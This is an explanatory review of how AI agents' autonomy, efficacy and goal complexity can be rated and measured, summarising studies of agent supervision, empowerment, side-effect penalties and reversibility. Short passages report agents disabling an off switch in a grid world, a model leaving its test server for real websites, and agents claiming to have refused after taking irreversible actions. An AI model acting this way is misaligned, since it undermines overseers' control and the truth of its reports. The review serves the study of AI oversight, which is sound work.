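Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks. If the required success rate is 80%, its autonomy is 4. Raising the required rate to 90% lowers its autonomy to 2, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The researchers examined 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) containing 72,342 tasks, and collected the available records of agents attempting them. An automated procedure then grouped each agent's actions, such as mouse clicks, into small steps with a recognisable purpose, and grouped those into larger steps. For example, a series of clicks becomes "switch between colour themes", which is part of "edit layout and theme". A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains. Each larger step also counts as a task, so one long attempt provides successes and failures at many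 levels of complexity.

Wang and colleagues preferred this count to the time a person would need, because people differ in skill. They also rejected a count of clicks, which depends on how a particular agent operates its tools. As a check, they had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. The count does not reflect how strongly the steps depend on one another or how much the environment changes during the task.

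Success rates dropped sharply as complexity increased, even in software engineering, which had the most test tasks. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had a complexity of six or less, so the records provide little evidence of how agents would manage longer ones. Agents did best at self-contained thinking and producing output. They did worse at finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

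The definition can mislead when an agent has trouble with simple tasks. If the required success rate is 80%, an agent that completes 85% of five-step tasks but only 70% of two-step tasks would have an autonomy of 5, and its owner might wrongly trust it with two-step tasks.

On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, the OpenHands scaffold did better than the SWE-agent scaffold, and Claude models did better than GPT models, especially at medium complexity. The records come from before March 2026 and understate what newer agents can do, but the method works for any agent that leaves a log. The method also helps users decide how to divide up work. In one example, a user wants an agent to program a learning algorithm with at least 80% reliability, but the success curve shows that the whole task is too complex. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent smaller parts of the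 task, such as writing a single loop.

An agent can score high on this measure and low on Feng's. For example, a trading agent may be able to manage a complicated series of orders but have to wait for approval of each one. A firm considering removing the approval step needs to know what the agent is able to do, while an investigator asking why nobody stopped a bad order needs to know what it was permitted to do without approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's single rating covers both ability and permission, so a rater who uses it should state which one decided the level.

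### Reading permissions from code

Some permissions are visible in an agent's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agents by reading this code without running it. This costs less than a live test and avoids the harm an agent might do during one. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for combining language models into agents. Three researchers each rated every application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

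| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated lower, middle, higher | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on exchanges between agents | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
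| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

Across all five attributes, the raters' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than expected by chance. Agreement was lowest on actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that a search for AutoGen's settings would miss.

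In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, the first two attributes belong largely to efficacy, since they concern what an agent can affect. The attribute closest to their idea of autonomy is the human in the loop. AutoGen has one setting for this, which determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

Raters can be misled even by a setting this explicit. One agent may talk to the user while several others work in the background without human input, and a rater who finds a person in the loop may overlook the background agents. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on the kind of action that needs approval. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a low-effort first check, but object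 that it misses how the user and the agent interact in practice.

The inspection also found that most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, although Composio's code consistently turned off the default that makes agents run code inside a protected container. The developers of a framework can therefore influence the autonomy and supervision of agents they have never seen through the defaults they choose.

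### How people supervise a coding agent

Users can also change the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. The researchers timed each turn, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and early January. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users were also gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model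 that does the same work with the same freedom has shorter turns.

Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the agent about ten times. Anthropic interprets both trends as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

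The agent also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

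Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and researchers who checked a sample by hand found that it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

Anthropic describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". This qualifies the claim that autonomy is a design decision. The developers of Claude Code chose the default and the range of options, but a new user who approves every command and an experienced user who approves none run the same product at different levels of autonomy. Under the driving standard, which applies to the design, both uses would get the same rating. Someone who rates an AI agent has to say whether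 the rating describes the default settings, the most permissive settings or what a particular user does.

Anthropic also argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. In one comparison, it cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. But a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised, and, as Anthropic notes, the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR counts human working time and Anthropic counts the agent's running time.

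Data from Anthropic's staff support the argument better. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These users were experts writing software, which they could test before release, so the finding may not carry over to work such as medicine or law.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

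Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that people should always keep some control. They grade agents by how much of a program's operation the model decides. At the lowest level, the program just displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it selects a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue with further steps. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it. The researchers call an agent fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

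They considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how an agent's benefits and risks change from level to level. Some benefits increase with autonomy, such as the amount of work an agent can take off its user. But errors also spread further, because a false belief that would have produced one bad answer can lead the agent to choose the wrong tool and then take a series of wrong actions. Steps that each look safe may be harmful together. An agent that is usually right also encourages people to trust it when it is wrong.

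The main argument against the highest level is that humans lose control. At the first four levels, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around the block in a way they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit of full autonomy and think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found the error.

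Mitchell and colleagues argue from foreseeable harms and one historical case, and don't give accident rates for agents at different levels. Anthropic's sample of tool calls suggests that risk also depends heavily on what an agent is doing. The researchers had Claude score groups of actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations. They are compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' main claim, since moving chemicals could become even more dangerous if nobody supervised it.

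A harder problem for their position is that "fully autonomous" could cover two different groups of agents. The sample code that Mitchell and colleagues give for their highest level creates a program from a user's request and runs it. That would describe today's coding agents, which routinely write and run new programs, often while a user watches and can interrupt. The phrase about predefined constraints suggests a narrower group, agents whose code can escape the limits that people have set. A ban would stop much of today's software development if it covered the first group, but little of it if it covered only the second.

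Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define full autonomy (A.5) by the absence of oversight. They consider it undesirable because the principal loses control, unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned with what people want and significantly limited. A program that plays games inside a sealed simulation might meet all three conditions. An agent with internet access and a company's bank details would fail the first. For powerful agents in the real world, this position therefore leads to much the same conclusion as Mitchell and colleagues'.

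The case for greater autonomy is strongest where human intervention comes too late or makes things worse. A car that detects a pedestrian one second ahead cannot wait for a person to approve braking. Feng and colleagues add that users may introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone if the information is too complex for them to understand. Users can also start approving requests without considering them when an agent asks hundreds of times a day.

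Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. It proposes instead that people be able to monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in this position, since such rules would make its agents slower to use, but the position is consistent with Feng and colleagues' warning about users who approve requests without reading them.

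In the missile incident, people had time to compare several warning systems. Emergency braking leaves no time for this, but the brake performs only one action, and engineers decide in advance when it should act. Cases like this justify letting an agent take particular actions without approval, but they do not require people to give up the ability to stop it. Even an L5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme has an off switch.

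An off switch gives less protection the longer a problem goes unnoticed and the more damage the agent can do in that time. A user who stops a report-writing agent after an hour may have lost only an hour, but a trading agent could lose a whole fund before anyone reads its log.

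## How much can an agent change in the world?

The damage an agent can do before anyone stops it depends on what it can change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this ability efficacy, and they rate it by combining the agent's causal impact with the kind of environment it acts in.

### Two factors in one rating

The first factor, causal impact, has four levels. An agent at the lowest level only observes. A constrained agent has few possible actions, or actions that do little, and its effects are usually local and temporary. An agent with intermediate impact makes substantial, lasting changes. An agent with comprehensive impact comes close to controlling its whole environment.

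The second factor is the kind of environment. A simulated environment is a closed space, such as a game, that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, the agent handles objects itself, and nobody can simply reset the result.

| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
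|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

For agents that do more than observe, the efficacy level can be calculated by adding points for impact and environment, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't present it this way. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and simulated, mediated and physical environments add 0, 1 and 2. A robot that can only nudge boxes along a warehouse shelf is E.3 (1 + 2), and so is a planning program whose advice changes how engineers run a city's traffic lights (2 + 1). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend this tie to show that a consequential environment can amplify limited abilities. A program that controls everything inside a sealed simulation is also E.3 (3 + 0).

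These ties depend on counting one step up in impact the same as one step from a mediated to a physical environment. If a rater numbered the environments 1 to 3 and multiplied instead of adding, the robot would score 3 and the planning program 4. If the rater also gave a sealed simulation a weight of zero, because nothing in it affects anyone, every agent in one would score zero. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the ratings heuristics and accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that two E.3 agents are equally dangerous.

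Under a strict reading, E.0, the rating for agents that only observe, fits only systems whose output nobody uses. For example, if a program monitors hospital patients and raises an alarm, nurses act on that alarm, and the mediated category is meant to capture this kind of effect.

### Where does a bank transfer happen?

The example that introduces efficacy, an adviser that recommends trades and a trader that executes them, does not fit the matrix well. The adviser's environment is mediated, because a client has to act on its recommendations. The trader's environment fits none of the three types, because a stock market is not a simulation, no person carries out the order, and the agent handles no tangible object. An agent that deletes a company's customer database or releases new code to a public website is just as hard to classify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to acknowledging this when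 they describe a language model with tools as acting mainly through a mediated environment but also more directly, through calls to other software.

A rater could stretch one of the existing categories to fit the market. Calling the market mediated, because people trade in it, would put the trader in the same category as the adviser. The rater could instead call it physical because each transaction changes a disk in a data centre, but then almost any program that saves a file would count as physical too. A trader with intermediate impact would be E.3 if the rater calls the market mediated and E.4 if the rater calls it physical.

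A fourth category, perhaps called "digital", could cover the real records, accounts and software that an agent changes without a person carrying out the change. Its borders would need some care:

- **With simulated environments.** The same deletion command is harmless in a test copy of a database and costly in the live one. The border would have to depend on whether anyone outside relies on the data, which the agent's code may not reveal.
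- **With physical environments.** Code that opens the gates of a dam is a digital action with a physical result. Raters would have to agree whether to classify an action by the first thing it touches or by its foreseeable effects.

The new category would also need a place in the order, but any fixed rank would be wrong for many agents. A place between mediated and physical seems natural, because the agent does not act through a person but someone can often restore lost files from a backup. However, nobody can recall a leaked medical record, and a failure in a national payment system could do more harm than a robot in a warehouse.

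Another solution is to drop the categories and rate the properties they are based on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others. A rater could answer those questions about a bank account without deciding whether a bank account is physical.

Defining the environment as the place where an agent's actions take effect would also help to separate efficacy from autonomy. Suppose a trading agent's owner starts requiring a person to approve each order. The agent's autonomy falls. Its efficacy rating falls too, because a human decision now stands between the agent and the market, which makes its environment mediated by definition. A regulator who treats the two ratings as independent evidence would count the same safeguard twice. Under the alternative definition, the approval requirement would lower only the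 autonomy rating.

### Speed, scale and reversibility

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that adding speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility as dimensions could improve the matrix. Because the matrix doesn't include speed, an agent that sends one payment an hour can fall in the same cell as one that sends a thousand a minute, even though a person watching the account could stop the slower agent after a single mistake.

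More surprisingly, neither factor includes the number of users, even though efficacy is supposed to rise sharply when a company builds an agent into a service used by hundreds of millions of people. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice has the same environment and the same kind of influence on each person whether it has ten users or ten million.

Reversibility affects both factors, but neither measures it separately. Effects at the constrained level are typically temporary, effects at the intermediate level last, and physical environments are hard to reset. An agent that can do nothing except permanently erase one archive is therefore hard to classify. It would count as constrained because it can do only one thing, but as intermediate or higher because the effect is permanent.

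### Counting reachable futures

For the first factor, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a possible measurement called empowerment. It dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's actions as a message that the agent sends through the world to its own sensors. If someone who saw only the final sensor reading could work out a lot about which actions the agent had taken, the agent has a lot of control. In symbols:

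Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent senses after the last of them. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. An agent has zero bits of empowerment if it has a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading, and one bit if it can reliably produce either of two distinguishable readings.

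Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment – An Introduction* that when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, suppose a robot on a square grid senses its own position and can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In two steps on open floor, it can reach 13 cells: the one it started in, the 4 adjacent cells and the 8 cells two moves away. Its empowerment is therefore 3.70 bits. In a corner, where walls block two of the four directions, it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

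To use this measure in the matrix, a rater needs a number between 0 and 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify impact as constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 up to 0.67, and comprehensive at 0.67 or more. They attribute the 0-to-1 scale to Klyubin and colleagues, but the 2005 definition is in bits and can exceed 1. Converting bits to the 0-to-1 scale requires a divisor, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not specify.

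One choice is the logarithm of the number of action sequences, which is the highest value possible if every sequence led somewhere different. With five actions and two steps there are 25 sequences, or 4.64 bits. The robot then scores 0.80 in the open and 0.56 in the corner, so it drops from comprehensive to intermediate impact by rolling into a corner. Changing how far ahead the rater looks has an even larger effect:

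| Steps ahead | Cells reachable (open, corner) | Empowerment in bits | Divided by log of sequences | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3 | 2.32, 1.58 | 1.00, 0.68 | Comprehensive in both |
| 2 | 13, 6 | 3.70, 2.58 | 0.80, 0.56 | Comprehensive, intermediate |
| 5 | 61, 21 | 5.93, 4.39 | 0.51, 0.38 | Intermediate in both |
| 11 | 265, 78 | 8.05, 6.29 | 0.32, 0.25 | Constrained in both |

The robot can reach more cells with every extra step, but its class falls because the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of cells they lead to. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of cells in the room would avoid this, but the class would then depend on the size of the room. Over two steps in a room of 100 cells, the robot would have intermediate impact both in the open and in a corner, while in a hall of a million cells it would be constrained everywhere.

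Leaving the figure in bits avoids an arbitrary divisor. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives empowerment in bits per window of time so that it can be compared with the number of goals a person might have. For instance, eight equally likely goals correspond to three bits. But two ratings in bits are comparable only if the raters used the same window and described states at the same level of detail.

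### What the agent senses and what it changes

Klyubin and colleagues count only the influence that an agent can perceive. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, they put a box on the grid. If the robot can push the box and see where the box ends up, its five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the robot can now finish in the same position with the box in different places. If the robot can push the box but not see it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere.

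That works for explaining how animals might choose what to do, but it is a poor way to judge risk. If an agent sent a thousand emails and never read a reply, almost none of the emails' effects on the recipients would count. A safety tester could correct this by replacing the agent's sensors with a record of everything people care about in the environment, but someone would have to decide what belongs in the record.

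An agent may also be wrong about its own powers. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If a company gives a coding agent administrator rights by mistake, the agent's objective empowerment rises at once, but its subjective empowerment rises only when it finds out. Efficacy depends on objective empowerment, whereas a tester who asks the agent what it can do would learn about its subjective empowerment.

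### Empowerment of language-model agents

Counting states becomes impossible when an agent works with text. A website has too many possible pages to list, and two differently worded descriptions of the same situation would count as two states. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead estimate empowerment from records of agents at work.

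The method turns each observation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains a system to pick out a later observation from the same run among candidates that come mostly from other runs. The system scores each candidate twice, first using only the current observation and then with the agent's action added. If knowing the action makes the true future much easier to recognise, the action had influence. The average difference between the two scores estimates that influence.

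Unlike the 2005 definition, this measure uses the actions that the agent tends to choose, not the best possible spread of actions, so Song and colleagues call the result effective empowerment. An agent that can delete every file but never does would score low, so a rater who wants to know what could go wrong would still need to look at its permissions.

The researchers could check the method against exact calculation in a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. Its estimates ranked states in much the same order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. The method also stayed accurate when the researchers varied the wording of the grid game's descriptions, with a typical error of 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting.

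The test most relevant to efficacy used a shopping site's administration pages. The researchers removed the automatic login, so agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when agents typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when they typed invalid ones. The estimate can be negative because it is an approximation, although true mutual information cannot. The estimate rose when the agent gained access to more of the site, even though nobody had told the system that logging in was important and the agent got no reward for it.

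High estimates could also mislead. On tasks in an imitation of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5 often failed but scored high, because in 40% of its runs it left the test server and visited real websites. Song and colleagues treat the score as inflated, which is fair if the aim is to predict success at the tasks. The score was more useful as a sign of efficacy, because visiting real websites took the agent out of a simulated environment.

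In a set of customer-service tasks, by contrast, smaller versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages. The score counted this variety as influence, although the agents had achieved almost nothing. A tester would have to read the logs to tell an escape from a string of errors.

Song and colleagues also note that their measure does not capture indirect influence on what others believe, decide and do. An agent in a mediated environment has only this kind of influence. A financial adviser that never learns whether its clients followed its advice could have near-zero empowerment even if that advice moves a great deal of money.

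### One bit can be a catastrophe

Even a perfect measurement of empowerment would leave out how much each outcome matters. For example, an agent on a hospital's network that controls only a decorative lamp with 1,024 colours would have 10 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can do nothing but delete the only copy of the patient records or leave it alone would have 1 bit.

For Klyubin and colleagues, the main advantage of using information theory is that the measure does not depend on the task or on what states mean. They wanted a single quantity that would apply to any animal or robot. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise calls empowerment "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". In the efficacy matrix, the kind of environment is supposed to account for importance, which empowerment leaves out. But the lamp and the records are on the same network, so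 the rater would choose the same environment for both and rank the lamp controller higher.

A rater who measures empowerment again after the deletion will find that it has fallen, because the agent could bring about two futures before deleting the records and only one afterwards. Irreversible actions often remove options in this way, so the loss of options might serve as a measure of damage. Researchers working on side effects have developed this idea furthest.

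### Measures of side effects

In this research, a side effect is a disruption that an agent causes without needing to. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the agent's task. The researchers subtract a penalty for disruption from the agent's reward. The penalty is meant to be larger than the reward gained by crossing the room a few seconds sooner, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

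The simplest penalty, unreachability, asks how hard it would be to get back to the original state. Any irreversible action receives the maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

Penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline → s) − R(now → s), 0)

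R is 1 if the agent can reach s immediately and 0 if it never can. In the simplest version, delays do not matter and R is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach. Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not mend, giving four possible states. With both intact, it can still reach all four. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. The penalty rises with the damage, but it is already 0.999 for breaking ten vases, so breaking a hundred barely increases it.

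Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of empowerment but found that this penalty could miss some losses. If an agent replaced a dish of sushi on a restaurant's conveyor belt with a vase, it would lose some possible futures and gain as many others, so its empowerment could stay the same even though the sushi is gone. Relative reachability would include the loss because it is calculated from each state separately.

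Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that empowerment is also too sensitive to how a designer encodes the agent's actions. For example, a grid robot with an extra command that moves it two cells at once has a higher two-step empowerment, though it could always have reached the same cells with more moves. They ask instead how an action would affect the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

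Penalty for action a = sum over goals i of |Q<sub>i</sub>(a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(nothing)|

Q<sub>i</sub>(a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a, and Q<sub>i</sub>(nothing) is how well it could do so after doing nothing for one step. The goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, apparently because an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many.

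The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch keeps more of its options than one that lets itself be shut down, so a penalty only for losses would leave the sabotage unpunished or even encourage it. Counting gains also brings the measure close to what efficacy is meant to capture, since an agent that acquires a password or a larger budget has become more powerful without breaking anything. The measure can still miss delayed effects. A version of the agent that compared only the next step disabled its off switch, and Turner and colleagues suggest comparing forecasts over several steps.

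Both measures depend on a baseline, the state the rater compares the result with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including a customer eating the sushi. If it is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back so that it falls. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing while driving on a winding road means a crash, so an agent compared with that baseline would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an agent runs a power grid, comparing its actions with inaction might count a blackout as no effect and keeping the lights on as a very large one.

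These penalties apply to single actions, while efficacy concerns everything an agent could do, so a rater could score the worst action available to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback, which would distinguish the hospital records from the lamp. But the exact calculation compares every state with every other, which is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world.

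### Which tool calls can someone undo?

For agents built on language models, a simpler approach is to label the tools by whether their effects can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) marks each tool as invertible, compensable or neither, and varies the share of reversible actions in tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel. *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026) also sorts agents' actions into reversibility classes. *POLAR* (2026) uses five tiers and gives each a score, where 0 means nobody can undo the action.

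| What is possible after the action | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An exact inverse | Adding a label that another call removes | Full weight |
| Reversal within a limit | Booking a room with free cancellation until Friday | Full weight before the limit, then 0 |
| Compensation | Buying a ticket that is refundable for a fee | Weight × (1 − share lost) |
| Nothing, because the action uses something up | Redeeming a single-use voucher | 0 |
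| Nothing, because the effect has left the system | Sending an email to a customer | 0 |

If the full weight is 1 and the fee is a fifth of the ticket price, buying the ticket scores 0.8. The room booking shows that reversibility depends on when an action is taken, since the same call is harmless on Thursday and final on Saturday. If a developer labelled the tool only once, before release, the label would not reflect this difference.

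Testers also need to check what the agent did rather than rely on what it reports. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when they should not act, found cases where an agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The test therefore compares the record of tool calls with the agent's final message.

Reversibility scores have the opposite weakness to empowerment. They identify actions that cannot be undone but don't measure how much harm those actions cause. An email with a spelling mistake scores 0, and so does an email that sends a hospital's patient records to a stranger. Two payment agents can use the same irreversible transfer tool when one has a limit of a hundred dollars and the other has access to a company's entire account. To distinguish them, a rater has to consider how much the worst transfer would cost.

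## How complex are the goals an agent can pursue?

One agent can only pay an invoice when asked, while another with the same payment tool and spending limit can organise a conference and pay its forty suppliers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover this difference with their rating for goal complexity. They compare a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder when the route is longer, when each junction offers more paths, and when someone has to follow several routes at once.

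A rating describes the most complex goal an agent can handle, which may be more than anyone currently asks of it. Applied to event planning, the six levels might look like this:

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0: none | Pursues no goal, so it is not an agent | A printed list of venues |
| GC.1: minimal | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | Email the programme to a speaker |
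| GC.2: low | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Find a date that suits twelve people, over several rounds of proposals |
| GC.3: intermediate | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Book a room, lunch and a projector for a workshop |
| GC.4: high | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Organise a large conference on a fixed budget |
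| GC.5: unbounded | Does all of this, generates its own goals and interprets vague objectives | "Do something to bring our field together" |

### A conference as a tree of subgoals

One way to see the structure of a goal is hierarchical planning, a method that AI researchers have used since the 1970s. The planner splits a broad goal into narrower ones and keeps splitting until it reaches actions it can carry out directly. Suppose an agent has to organise a free two-day conference for 200 people with $60,000. Its plan might have a strategic level at the top, a tactical level in the middle and an operational level of single actions at the bottom:

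- Hold the conference
  - Secure a venue ($30,000)
    - Request quotes, check dates, pay the deposit
  - Feed 200 people ($16,000)
    - Ask about diets, choose a menu, place the order
  - Bring in the speakers ($14,000)
    - Send invitations, agree on topics, book travel
  - Register the audience
    - Open the form, send reminders, close the list

The tree leaves out much of what makes the job hard. The subgoals have an order, since the agent should not pay the deposit before the main speaker has agreed to the date. They also share a budget, so a cheaper venue outside the city would leave more for travel, but fewer people might come. The budget is a constraint, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard "achieve X without letting Y happen" as a more complex goal than X alone. The goal can also change during the work. If 230 people register, meals at $80 each cost another $2,400 and the plan no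 longer fits the budget. The agent then has to close registration, find a cheaper menu or do without a speaker.

The conference requires GC.4 because its subgoals depend on one another and some are difficult in themselves, such as persuading a famous researcher to come. If prices were fixed and no choice affected another, an agent could work through the subgoals one by one, and GC.3 would be enough.

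The levels cover subgoals, their order and the balance between them, but not constraints or changing goals, both of which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list as sources of complexity. It is therefore unclear how to rate an agent that draws up an excellent plan for an event but overspends when a speaker cancels.

A rater also has to check whether the model or a programmer broke the goal into subgoals. If a programmer wrote the subgoals into the scaffold, the model only has to complete one small step at a time, and the system might run a good conference without being able to break down any goal by itself. The rater could test this by asking it to organise a trade fair, for which nobody has written a list of subgoals. A scaffold can also justify a higher rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that memory lets an agent carry out a plan over a long period, which a conference needs, so the same model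 can have a higher goal complexity in a system that stores its earlier decisions.

### Why theoretical measures rank goals badly

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to quantify goal complexity. One is Kolmogorov complexity, which here means the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. But a goal with a short description can be very hard to achieve. Describing the goal of winning at Go takes little more than the rules of the game, which fit into a small computer program. Any office printer can print 500 name badges, but that goal requires a longer description because a list of unrelated names can't be compressed much.

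Another suggestion, Shannon entropy, measures how unpredictable a goal is. The entropy is 10 bits for an agent that receives one of 1,024 equally likely errands, even if every errand is trivial, and zero for an agent whose goal is always to win at Go. Entropy may reflect the variety of an agent's work, but it doesn't measure how intricate any one goal is.

Computational complexity theory seems more promising because it deals with difficulty directly. It sorts problems into classes by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but may not be able to find one that fast. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that GC.1 goals typically correspond to problems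 in P, GC.3 and GC.4 goals often correspond to problems in NP, and GC.5 extends to undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

Linking levels of goal complexity to computational complexity classes raises several difficulties. Every problem in P is also in NP, so membership in NP does not place a goal above GC.1. The classes also describe whole families of problems, whereas an agent usually has one particular goal, such as planning a conference with eight possible venues. For example, Go generalised to boards of any size and played under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo only GC.2, below the level they link to NP. AlphaGo also needs only to beat its opponent, not to solve Go, just as a conference planner needs a good timetable and not the best one possible. At GC.5, the difficulty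 is that an AI agent is itself a program, so it cannot solve an undecidable problem in general.

AlphaGo's low rating makes more sense if the scale measures the structure of a goal and not its difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat AlphaGo as pursuing one goal, the highest probability of winning, whereas a human player might divide a game into subgoals, such as defending a corner. Judged by structure, booking a room, lunch and a projector is a more complex goal than beating the world's best Go player. An agent's rating therefore doesn't show whether it can do difficult things.

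A measure based on systems theory would count the interacting parts of a goal and the ways they affect one another. This comes closest to capturing what makes the conference hard, but the count depends on how finely someone divides the goal, since "feed 200 people" could be one part or 200.

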